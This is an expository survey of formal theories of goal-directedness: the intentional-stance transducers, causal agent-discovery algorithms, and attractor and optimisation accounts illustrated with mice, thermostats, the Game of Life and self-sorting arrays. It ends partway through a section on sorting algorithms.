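In *Formalising the intentional stance*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) interpret only a system's outward behaviour, leaving out its internal states. Their basic object is a *transducer*, which produces an output with certain probabilities, takes an input, and then becomes a new transducer whose probabilities may depend on that output and input. The searching mouse starts as a transducer that goes to A and, after finding A empty, becomes one that goes to B.

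A policy is a transducer that takes in sensor values and produces actions. A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that works the other way round, taking in actions and producing sensor values. At each step it also produces a signal for either "success" or "nothing", which the system does not see. A policy's score S is its probability of succeeding at least once, and further successes add nothing:

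S = P(success now) + P(no success now) × S(from the next step on, given no success now).

A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher score. We may then say that the system behaves as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted to succeed there. The environment need not resemble the real one.

A teleo-environment therefore represents both what a system believes and what it wants in a single object. Inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, usually takes the environment as known and infers only the reward.

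### Which systems have an interpretation

Every system can be consistently interpreted as having at least one goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* describes a "doom" environment, in which success never occurs. Every policy scores 0 there, so every policy is optimal, including those of a stone and a tossed coin. For POMDPs, a reward of zero everywhere also gives every system a consistent interpretation, if there is only one hidden state and so nothing to learn.

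A stricter condition is that some teleo-environment makes a system's behaviour *uniquely* optimal, so that knowing the environment is enough to know what the system will do. Every deterministic system meets this condition, so we cannot distinguish agents from devices by optimality alone. No other system meets it, as long as all policies are available for comparison.

Take a system that always outputs L, and let the only alternative output be R. Imagine an environment that gives success with probability 3/4 at the first step. It does the same at each later step as long as every output so far has been L, but a single R ends all chance of success. The probability that the always-L system has still not succeeded after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards 0, so its score is 1. Any other policy has some chance of producing an R before it has succeeded. For a system that chooses by tossing a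 coin, the score satisfies

S = 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 × S,

which gives 6/7, or about 0.86. Always outputting L is the only way to score 1.

No environment can single out the coin-flipper in this way. Suppose there is one choice, and L brings success with probability p and R with probability q. The coin-flipper scores (p + q)/2, which equals the larger of p and q only if p = q. With any fixed number of choices, a coin-flipper is optimal only where every policy is. With unlimited steps there are exceptions. If the first L brings success no matter when it comes, the coin-flipper is certain to succeed eventually, while a system that always outputs R never does. But always outputting L works just as well, so the coin-flipper is not the only optimal policy. In general, a random policy is a mixture of other policies and its score is the weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them must do as well.

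### Updating as if nothing has worked yet

Beliefs have to keep making sense as a system continues to act. McGregor and colleagues prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. This resembles Richard Bellman's principle for planning problems, that the remainder of an optimal plan must be optimal for the situation that the earlier steps led to. The update resembles Bayes' rule and takes into account the action and the sensor value, but it also assumes that success has not yet occurred, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this update *value-laden filtering*.

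Suppose that an observer credits a system with even odds between two environments. One is a dud, which never gives success, and the other gives success half the time on every trial. The system makes one trial and cannot see how it went. Ordinary updating leaves the probability of a dud at 1/2, because the system has received no information. Value-laden filtering supposes that the trial failed, which was certain with the dud and had a probability of 1/2 otherwise. The probability of a dud becomes

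(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3.

After a second unseen trial it is 4/5.

The system's goal is to succeed once. If it has already succeeded, nothing it does from now on matters, so it should choose its actions as if it has not yet succeeded. This may look too pessimistic, since the system has no evidence of failure, but its actions only matter in that case.

In another example from McGregor and colleagues, the difference affects what the system should do. The system has a 0.9 probability of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where only action A can bring a second success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where only action B can bring success. It cannot tell X from Y. Under ordinary updating, it is probably in X, which favors A. But if the right action always works, choosing A leaves the chance of succeeding at least once at 0.9, while choosing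 B raises it to 1.

Ordinary updating is still available if the observer describes the environment differently. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* shows that we can rewrite any teleo-environment so that success happens at most once, without changing any policy's score. In the earlier example, after one unseen trial, the rewritten environment has a probability of 1/2 of being a dud, 1/4 of having already given its one success and 1/4 of still being able to give it. The second case does not affect the choice of action, and leaving it out gives two-to-one odds for the dud, as before. So any optimal system has at least one interpretation in which its beliefs follow the usual form of Bayes' rule.

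### When memory is limited

Few real systems are optimal among all conceivable policies. McGregor and colleagues therefore also consider policies that are optimal within a restricted class, such as those that need no more than a given amount of memory. For these policies, the uniqueness and updating results can both fail.

They show this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle in decision theory. A motorway has infinitely many identical exits, and the driver wants to turn off at the second. A driver with no memory cannot tell the exits apart, so must drive on with the same probability p at each one. The probability of passing the first exit and turning off at the second is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal strategy for a driver without memory, although the resulting behaviour is random.

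Now suppose this driver has passed the first exit. Value-laden filtering gives an environment in which turning off immediately brings success. A driver who turned off with probability 0.9 would now do better than one who tosses a coin, so tossing a coin is no longer optimal for the updated beliefs, even among drivers without memory. The observer can attribute the original problem to the driver, but not beliefs that develop from it in the required way.

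*Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves that updating works if switching from one policy in the class to another at any point always yields a policy in the class. A driver without memory can't switch this way, because that would require remembering having passed an exit. The problem remains with limited memory, since the paper constructs a case in which updating fails for any fixed number of memory states. Real organisms have limited memory, so the guarantee that attributed beliefs will update coherently may not cover many of the systems biologists want to interpret.

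### Does triviality defeat the view?

If every system is optimal for the doom environment, saying that a system has a goal seems uninformative. Even an interpretation that singles out one behaviour can be uninformative if the only belief it attributes to the system is that it must do exactly what it does.

McGregor and colleagues regard the existence of many interpretations as "a strength of our approach rather than a weakness". Taking the intentional stance is a choice, and they think a formal account should also leave open how to take it. One observer may interpret the searching mouse as looking for cheese and another as looking for water, and the mathematics should allow both interpretations if the behaviour fits both.

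This is a good answer to the objection that there are too many interpretations, but not to the objection that there is always at least one. Several interpretations of the mouse can each be informative, but a test that every system passes can't separate systems with goals from those without. McGregor and colleagues accept this, calling their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to detect agents by their optimality.

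Their framework also cannot yet rank permissible interpretations. They call this a crucial missing component, because Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that interpretationists like Dennett attribute beliefs and desires to a system only if doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact does. This requirement keeps thermometers from counting as believers. Adding it to the framework would bring back the comparison between agents and devices that the permissibility approach set aside. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the answer lies instead in the limits on what a system can compute, but they have not worked this out.

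Triviality defeats the idea that having a goal just means having a permissible interpretation, but particular interpretations still have content. An observer can propose a specific pair of beliefs and goals and find that it doesn't fit the system. For example, if the mouse had tried C first, that would have ruled out the interpretation that it wants cheese as soon as possible and thinks A is the most likely place to find it.

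Internal states may also help to separate trivial interpretations from interesting ones. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) considers systems that keep something within limits. The observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of the system and its environment. The system is a good regulator if some of these joint states form a subset that the system and its environment never leave once inside. In each internal state, the observer attributes to the system the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the subset. The paper proves that these beliefs, which specify what is possible but not how probable it is, always update consistently.

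The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its attributed belief never changes, however complicated that belief may be. A thermostat can be assigned different beliefs about the temperature when it is "on" and when it is "off", and a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues have not defined a measure of this difference, but it gives an observer a reason to take the interpretation of the detective more seriously than that of the doorstop.

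A thermostat that keeps a room between 19 °C and 21 °C also keeps it between 15 °C and 30 °C, so both ranges are permissible goals. Permissibility therefore does not determine the number on the thermostat's dial, and the observer has to choose a range before the theorem applies. Permissibility also does not require anyone to find out what the thermostat would do if its heater started cooling the room, whereas Kenton and colleagues use changes of that kind to test whether a system has a goal.

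## Goals as sensitivity to what one's actions bring about

According to Kenton and colleagues, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would set other prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Profit is the firm's goal because its price changes serve profit. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water well, but it has no goal, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

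### Why observation is not enough

A mouse that wants cheese and one that turns right out of habit behave alike on the icy floor, where the cheese is usually on the right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mice time to learn, the mouse that wants cheese will switch sides and the other won't. The mice differ in what they would do under such an intervention, even if nobody ever carries it out.

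Kenton and colleagues raise this point against Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. Because that method considers only what a system actually does, it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. It also reveals little about a system that makes a single choice between two options, because the description of its behaviour is already about as short as it can be. But even such a simple policy can adapt. MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure relies on observed situations, accept that interventions might distinguish a true goal from one that merely happens to fit the behaviour.

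The system has to be able to find out about the change. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese once, a mouse that wants cheese will still go right.

### Variables for how things work

To express this, Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. *Object-level variables* describe what happens in a trial. In the mouse example, these are the mouse's choice D, its position X, and whether it gets the cheese, U. Each has a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, which specifies how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. D̃ is the mouse's decision rule, X̃ is the probability p that the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and Ũ is the probability q that the cheese is on the right. A diagram of the causal links among both kinds of variable is called a *mechanised causal graph*.

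An experimenter intervenes on X by picking up the mouse and putting it on the left in one trial, and on X̃ by changing the ice for all trials. After changing the ice, the experimenter can wait for the mouse to finish learning and then infer its new decision rule from a long run of trials.

An arrow between two mechanisms means that changing one changes the other when everything else is held fixed. Causal models often assume there are no such arrows. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, however mountainous it is. Decision rules are an exception, and their arrows run against the order of events. The mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but the arrow between the mechanisms goes from Ũ to D̃, because the mouse has learned from earlier trials where the cheese tends to be.

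These arrows do not yet distinguish ends from means, since the mouse adapts to the ice as well as to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues therefore call an arrow from W̃ to Ṽ *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

- Ṽ still responds to W̃ when W no longer affects anything else, so W matters for its own sake.
- Ṽ stops responding to W̃ when V no longer affects anything, so V was adapting because of its consequences.

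V is then a decision and W is a utility.

### The discovery algorithm

The procedure for finding agents has four steps.

1. For each ordered pair of variables, fix all the others by intervention and vary the first. If the second changes, draw an arrow to it.
2. Check each arrow between mechanisms against the two conditions, and mark it as terminal if it meets both.
3. Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism.
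4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Every agent must have decisions that affect its own utilities, and separate agents must not share a utility. Agents must choose the best available policy after any intervention. If several policies are equally good, agents must break the tie the same way each time. Only decisions may have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

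The theorem assumes a system that consists of optimising agents and shows that the algorithm will find them. It doesn't show the converse, that whatever the algorithm labels as an agent is one.

Kenton and colleagues also describe two cases in which the algorithm fails because the first assumption does not hold. If a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, the algorithm reports a single agent. It also misses an agent whose choice can benefit it only by changing how another agent adapts to its policy, as making a threat might.

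### Testing a mouse, a thermostat and a stone

For the mouse, going right has an expected utility of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and going left has p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The difference between them is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

so right is the better choice if p and q are both above one half or both below it. The table shows what each mouse does once it has had time to learn.

| Situation | Value of right | Value of left | Cheese-seeker | Habitual right-turner |
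|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | right |
| Cheese mostly on the left (q = 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | right |
| Ice usually carries the mouse to the opposite side (p = 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.70 | left | right |
| Both changes | 0.70 | 0.30 | right | right |
| Ice only a little worse (p = 0.6) | 0.58 | 0.42 | right | right |

The cheese-seeker's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, so arrows run from X̃ and Ũ to D̃. The ice and the cheese do not respond to the mouse's rule or to each other. The last row shows that one failed test proves little, because the rule responds only to changes large enough to make a different action best.

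If the experimenter hands out cheese by tossing a coin, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice. The arrow from X̃ is therefore not terminal, and position is only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut off. If the experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square whatever it chooses, the mouse also stops adapting to where the cheese is. The arrow from Ũ therefore meets both conditions and is terminal, which makes D a decision and U its utility.

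As with maximum entropy goal-directedness, a mouse that runs away from cheese gets the same result as one that runs toward it, so an observer also has to check the direction of the mouse's response.

The thermostat's causal graph is a loop, which the formalism doesn't allow among object-level variables, but the present temperature, the switch and the later temperature can be treated as three variables in a chain. If someone replaces the heater with a unit that cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on below 20 °C, and the room keeps getting colder. The switch responds to the temperature, but the rule connecting them doesn't change when the unit does, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

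For a falling stone, the variables could be its release height, its speed and the force of its landing. Putting a cushion underneath changes the landing but not how the stone falls. An experimenter who strengthened gravity would change how it falls, but only by altering that mechanism directly. No arrow connects the mechanisms, and the algorithm returns an ordinary causal graph with no decisions or utilities.

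### Whose adaptation counts

If the thermostat's designers had known that the unit would cool the room, they would have made the switch work the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. An outside observer can recover the written goal of 20 °C, but only if the system being tested includes the people who wrote it.

Kenton and colleagues treat trained systems the same way. A policy produced by reinforcement learning is usually frozen after training and would change only if somebody retrained it in a different environment. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy by itself. They consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

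Tom Everitt, a co-author, extended the idea to evolution in a discussion of Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper. Humans would have different spinal reflexes if they had evolved under different conditions, so he attributes the agency behind a reflex to evolution. He contrasts such cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but he suspects that ants don't quite qualify.

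An experimenter could place *E. coli* where an attractive chemical no longer leads to food. A cell that responds only to the chemical would keep swimming towards it, and the goal of feeding would belong to the evolving lineage rather than the cell. If the cell's metabolism also affects where it swims, the cell might change course. That would be some evidence that the cell itself has the goal, provided the change counts as a new policy and not as the old policy responding to a new input.

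Including the creation process in the test is less helpful for goals that nobody wrote. Suppose training gives a network an aim its designers did not intend. Retraining it in a changed environment would again favour whatever earned the written reward, so testing the whole process would tend to reveal the reward rather than the unintended aim. Testing the frozen network alone would generally find no agent.

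### A mistake about actors and critics

Kenton and colleagues use the algorithm to correct a mistake about *actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The action changes the state of the world, and that state determines the actual reward. The critic's only goal is to predict accurately, and the actor's is to follow the critic.

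A modeller could reasonably treat the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the machinery. The standard analysis of the resulting graph implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state or the reward, because neither lies on the path from the critic's predictions to the critic's utility. In practice the system does steer towards high reward, and in 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano questioned the method for this reason.

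Suppose one lever pays 3 and another pays 5, and the critic has learned this. The actor pulls the second lever. If the payouts swap, the critic's predictions change and the actor moves to the first lever. But the algorithm holds all other mechanisms fixed when it tests a pair. With the predictions held at 3 and 5, the actor keeps pulling the second lever after the swap, so it does not respond to the payouts directly. It does respond if the experimenter changes the predictions.

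The correct graph therefore contains two agents, a critic whose utility is accuracy and an actor whose utility is predicted reward, so an analysis designed for one agent does not apply. Kenton and colleagues also consider a coarser graph accurate, one that leaves out the critic and has a single agent pursuing the real reward. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, later proved this by showing that the coarse and detailed models give matching results under corresponding interventions.

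### Who decides what is a mechanism

Before the algorithm can run, somebody has to divide the variables into mechanisms and object-level variables. MacDermott and colleagues object that the theory doesn't specify how to do this. In their example, a mouse that sees where the cheese is and moves has the same causal structure as the mouse on the ice. The algorithm finds an agent if the cheese's location is classed as a mechanism and the mouse's response to it as a decision rule, but not if both are classed as object-level variables.

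The same problem affects a trained network that learns from what it observes while its weights stay frozen. It counts as an agent if the modeller treats this learning as a change of policy, but not if the modeller treats the network as one fixed policy with a long memory.

Ryan Carey, a co-author of earlier work on agents' incentives, made a similar objection in response to Kenton and colleagues' summary. Physical systems do not come with labels for what counts as a policy or which of its causes represent the system's influence on the world. He doubted that these questions have objectively right answers and thought the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

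Everitt replied that repetition provides a natural division between the object level, which covers what happens within a round, and mechanisms, which cover what carries over between rounds. For example, when a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines, its choice rule in the second round depends on what it chose and won in the first. If we leave the first round's events out of the graph, this dependence becomes a direct arrow from the machines' payout rates to the program's rule.

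This works well for slot machines and for mice in repeated trials. But Roman Leventov, another commenter on Kenton and colleagues' post, pointed out that people can change their policy in response to a single event, and that others can anticipate this. A round's events then can't be cleanly separated from its fixed rules. The reply also doesn't help with something that happens only once.

### Degrees of agency and impossible experiments

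The algorithm gives a yes-or-no answer, so a system that adapts to only one extreme change counts as an agent, just like one that adapts to everything. MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness, a graded alternative that doesn't need mechanism labels.

The experiments can also be impossible to carry out, since nobody can rerun the evolution of the spinal reflex in a different world. Even in a simulation, the number of tests grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten two-valued variables, ruling out a single arrow means trying all 256 combinations of the other eight. Zachary Kenton suggested merging variables to reduce the number of tests. He expected that merging would usually preserve whether there is any agent, but not the number of agents or which variables are decisions. He had no results to confirm this.

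Leventov argued that a mechanism nobody can intervene on is a product of the modeller's imagination. Everitt answered that an experiment can clarify what a claim means even if nobody can run it, and that he saw this as the main value of the work. Some later papers have used the definition this way, including *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its account of agency on the informal definition. But an experiment that nobody can run doesn't help a biologist decide between two proposed goals.

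*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects instead that such approaches describe agents from the outside and don't explain how a system initiates an action. Richens and Everitt (2024) give a partial answer in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain type, a system that chooses nearly optimally after a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

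The proof recovers the model from the points at which the system's decision changes. Suppose a spectator bets on whether the cheese is on the left or the right, where q is the probability that it starts on the right. An experimenter moves it to the left with a known probability r and otherwise leaves it alone, so it ends up on the right with probability (1 − r)q. A perfect bettor switches from right to left when this falls below one half. If the switch comes at r = 4/9, then q must be 0.9, so the bettor's choices reveal what it has learned about the cheese. The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, so it applies to the spectator but not to the mouse.

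Jørgensen and colleagues relax some of the other limits. They define a utility as a function of the variables, so it no longer has to be a variable in the graph. Since a constant utility would make anything an agent, they call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour changes in response to other mechanisms. This excludes the stone and the habitual mouse, but a system that does adapt can still be assigned a constant utility, so the cheese-seeker still qualifies as a non-trivial agent that is indifferent to everything.

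Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how well a group can be treated as one agent. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new results by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility. Compared with predicting no change, this method reduced the error by 89% when the median vote decided, and by 95% under a system that charges voters for their effect on others. It increased the error by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided. This measure makes collective agency a matter of degree, but the modeller still has to specify which variables are mechanisms.

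## Goals as states to which a system returns

An approach older than the causal one uses only the states that a whole system can be in and a rule for how one state leads to the next, without requiring anyone to identify mechanisms. On this view, a goal is a small set of states that the system reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. A thermostat's goal is the narrow band of temperatures around 20 °C that the room returns to after someone opens a window.

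In mathematics, an *attractor* is a set of states that a system approaches and then stays in or near. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states that lead to it. An attractor can be a single state or a cycle of states, as when a heater keeps switching on and off and the temperature rises and falls slightly around 20 °C.

### Sixteen states

Suppose a system has sixteen states, numbered 0 to 15. At each step it halves its number and rounds down. From 15 it goes to 7, 3, 1 and 0, where it stays. Every other state also leads to 0 in four steps or fewer, so 0 is the only attractor and all sixteen states are in its basin.

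An observer who doesn't know the starting state has sixteen possibilities to consider. After one step only 0 to 7 are left, then 0 to 3, then 0 and 1, and after four steps only 0. Each step halves the number of possibilities, which is a narrowing of one bit, so the total is

log₂ 16 − log₂ 1 = 4 bits.

If somebody moves the system from 0 to 13, it goes to 6, 3, 1 and back to 0. The next state depends only on the present one, so a disturbance has the same effect as starting from a different state. The system therefore returns to 0 after any disturbance that keeps it within the sixteen states and doesn't change the rule.

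### From plasticity to attractors

The idea grew out of the feedback theory of purpose. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, Richard Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1977 tried to say what makes a process goal-directed without mentioning minds. As Okasha recounts, Nagel relied on *plasticity*, the system's ability to reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence*, its ability to make up for disturbances on the way. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. The kidneys remove more water if the level rises, and the muscles release more if it falls.

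In *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, Heylighen uses attractors to derive both properties and a third, *equifinality*, the tendency of different starting states to lead to the same end. The sixteen-state system has all three. It can reach 0 through 7 or through 6, it returns from 13, and it ends at 0 wherever it starts.

Flint (2020), in *The Ground of Optimization*, arrived at nearly the same definition from computer science. An *optimising system* is one that tends to move from a broad basin towards a small set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly adjusts it in small steps that reduce (x² − 2)². If somebody overwrites x while the program is running, the program will still arrive at 1.414.

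The basin does not contain every number, although Flint says that the first estimate can be any of them. With the step size in Flint's code, an estimate of 5 comes back to 1.414, but −5 goes to −1.414, and 100 leads to larger and larger numbers until the program fails. Flint does accept that every basin has an edge, and says that a system pushed beyond it "dies".

Unlike the program, a tree has no written objective, yet it grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and may grow a new trunk after somebody cuts it down. Flint argues that the tree can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it isn't what makes this one grow. One can identify the target without deciding where the agent ends, which is an advantage over accounts that need a boundary between an agent and its environment.

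### The marble in the bowl

A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone pushes it. It has plasticity and persistence, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, examines five versions of this requirement and finds that each admits or excludes the wrong systems.

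| Requirement | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes its length |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles don't qualify, because each responds only to the water in the blood |
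| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing ones | Most real goal-directed systems don't qualify, because they match each disturbance with an equal response |
| The match comes from how the system is built, not just from laws of nature | The marble qualifies, because breaking the bowl ends the match |

Bedau concludes that the approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value. Bedau also objects that it can misidentify the goals of faulty systems. If a thermostat's dial is set to 20 °C but its sensor reads five degrees too low, the room will keep returning to 25 °C, and the attractor account will give 25 °C as the goal.

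Heylighen answers the marble example by requiring a goal to be an attractor *far from equilibrium*. *Goal-directedness* (2001), which he wrote with Cliff Joslyn for Principia Cybernetica Web, explains that a stable system returns to its resting state without effort, but a goal-directed one has to work to hold a state that would not otherwise last. The marble stays at the bottom of the bowl without using energy, whereas a warm room in winter starts to cool as soon as the heater stops. This requirement also excludes the pendulums but keeps the kidneys and muscles, which use energy.

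Requiring a goal-directed system to be far from equilibrium doesn't exclude a candle flame, which needs a constant supply of wax and air and recovers from a light draught. CLEA's *A Research Story*, an account of the project on goal-directedness at Heylighen's research centre in Brussels, discusses a similar case. A liquid heated from below can form convection cells, in which it circulates. These cells are far from equilibrium, but a slightly smaller difference in temperature may destroy them, so CLEA doesn't count them as effectively goal-directed. CLEA also requires the system to withstand a wide range of disturbances, but doesn't yet know how large its basin of attraction, the set of states from which it returns, must be. CLEA's main candidates for goal-directed systems are chemical networks that produce their own components.

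Okasha raises a different objection, which appealing to energy doesn't resolve. A salmon swims towards the stream where it hatched, but the stream has dried up. The salmon can't reach the end state from anywhere, so that state isn't an attractor, yet the salmon seems to have the same goal as it would in a wet year. Saying that the drought has put the salmon outside its basin doesn't help, because it would mean that the salmon lacks this goal while it is swimming upstream. An account based on beliefs has less trouble here, as it did with the mouse that searches an empty maze, because the salmon only has to behave as if the stream were there.

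### Death, disorder and counting

The halving rule could also describe fifteen rabbits on an island where half the population dies each year and none are born. Bringing in more rabbits only delays extinction, so extinction is an attractor with a wide basin, but it would be odd to call it the rabbits' goal. Disorder is also an attractor, since a closed system tends towards a uniform mixture given enough time. Heylighen's condition excludes both, because neither an extinct population nor a uniform mixture has to do any work to stay as it is.

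Flint excludes the universe's tendency towards disorder because the target is too large. Almost all possible arrangements of the universe's matter are already close to maximum disorder, so the target contains nearly the whole basin, and the universe is at most an extremely weak optimising system. The same reasoning excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back any that has got out, so its target is no smaller than its basin. This reasoning should exclude death too, because far more arrangements of a rabbit's atoms make a dead rabbit than a live one.

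But how small a target is depends on how one counts. Suppose that state 0 of the sixteen-state system stands for a million microscopic arrangements, and each of the other states for just one. The narrowing is now

log₂(1,000,015 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.00002 bits

instead of 4, although the system does exactly what it did before.

This is a particular difficulty for Flint, who defines optimising systems as physically closed. In the sixteen-state system, states 6 and 7 both lead to 3, so the present state doesn't determine the past one. Under the standard laws of physics, two different exact states of a closed system never merge. When the marble comes to rest, its energy has warmed the bowl and the air, and the molecules still move differently depending on where it started. The number of possible states shrinks only if the observer counts the marble's positions and ignores the molecules. So whether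 the system has an attractor of this kind depends on the choice of variables, even though the marble's return to the bottom is a physical fact.

Krakovna and Kumar looked for a better measure of size in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares that are either alive or dead. A live square with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead square with exactly three comes alive, and every other square is dead at the next step. One can measure the size of a set of boards by the number of boards in it, the number of live squares on those boards, or the length of the shortest program that describes the set. Krakovna and Kumar found no measure that was clearly right.

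They also had trouble classifying the empty board, where every square is dead. It is a single state, so by simple counting it is the smallest possible target, and it absorbs stray live squares that are too few to survive. They first classed it as an optimising system, but withdrew the example after noticing that any finite pattern absorbs stray squares in the empty areas around it, so every pattern would qualify.

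### Robustness as a matter of degree

Some researchers accept the marble as an optimiser. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, counts attractors as optimisers and describes agents as a more interesting class of them. Flint also counts a ball in a valley, but only as a weak case, because a barrier across the slope would stop it. A robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. Adding the robot keeps the target the same and lets the system withstand many more kinds of disturbance. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, because changing a single bit in the robot's memory may disable the robot.

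Krakovna and Kumar define this formally for the Game of Life. Let p be a pattern, C a set of possible surroundings for it, and P a set of target boards. Then p is *robust* for P within C if placing p in any of the surroundings in C produces a board that eventually reaches P. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds. The system looks more like an optimiser as C gets larger and P gets smaller.

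One of their examples is an *eater*, a stationary pattern that destroys the small moving patterns, called gliders, that hit it. If C contains all boards on which gliders are heading for the eater and nothing else is alive, and P contains only the board with the eater on its own, then the eater is robust for P within C. A glider knocked off course doesn't return to its path, just as a satellite knocked out of its orbit doesn't return to it.

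This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, but the degree is hard to express as one number. The robot-and-ball system withstands more barriers than the ball alone but fewer changes to its memory, so giving it a single score requires someone to decide how much each kind of disturbance counts.

### Retargetability

Flint also distinguishes the marble from the robot by *retargetability*, which is whether a very small change can give a system a different target while leaving it just as robust. A few changes in the robot's memory will make it take the ball somewhere else, but no microscopic change will make the marble roll to a new place in the valley. A tree is in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

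Krakovna and Kumar's definition requires a list of possible goals and a single set of surroundings C. A pattern is retargetable for the list if, for each goal on it, some small change produces a pattern that is robust for that goal within C. A *glider gun* sends out an endless stream of gliders, and turning the gun changes which quarter of the board they enter. This changes many squares but takes few words to describe, so whether the change is small again depends on the measure.

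The sixteen-state system becomes retargetable if it stores a second number, t, and at each step halves the first number's distance from t, rounding the distance down. With t = 9, the first number goes from 15 to 12, then 10, then 9. Resetting t gives the system a new target. But t is now part of the state, so there are 256 states and sixteen attractors, each with a basin of sixteen states. The system still repairs any change to the first number, but not a change to t.

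Krakovna and Kumar suspect that this conflict is general. A pattern that is easy to retarget is close to many others with different targets, so its surroundings may retarget it by accident.

Retargetability separates the marble from the robot, but it gives higher scores to systems that store their target in one place, such as a thermostat with a dial. Those are the systems closest to having a written objective. A tree scores lower, although its growth is a much better example of an emergent goal. Retargetability therefore seems to measure how a system stores its target more than whether it has one.

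### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for unwritten goals in sorting programs. Their interest came from biology, where a tadpole's facial features still move to the right places as it becomes a frog, even after experimenters scramble them. A real cell might always contain some undiscovered mechanism that explains this, but a sorting program is short enough to read in full, so it can't contain a hidden one.

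An ordinary sorting program has one controller that puts a list of numbers in order. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each of 100 numbers, which they call cells, its own rule:

- A *bubble* cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
- An *insertion* cell swaps with a larger left neighbour, but only once all the cells to its left are in order.
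- A *selection* cell has a position it is trying to take, at first the far left, and swaps with the occupant if its own number is smaller.

All three rules sorted the array. The experimenters then froze some cells so that they no longer moved by themselves. With one, two and three frozen cells that others could still push, arrays of bubble cells ended with an average of 0, 0.8 and 2.64 cells out of order. When nothing could move the frozen cells, the averages were 1.91, 3.72 and 5.37. The versions with a central controller made more errors. Sorted order is a good example of an attractor with graded robustness, but it is hardly an unwritten goal, since every rule sends smaller numbers to the left.

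The experiments also produced two regularities that no line of code mentions. One was that an array sometimes became less sorted before it became more sorted. Zhang and colleagues call this delayed gratification and measure it by

(later gain − earlier loss) / earlier loss.

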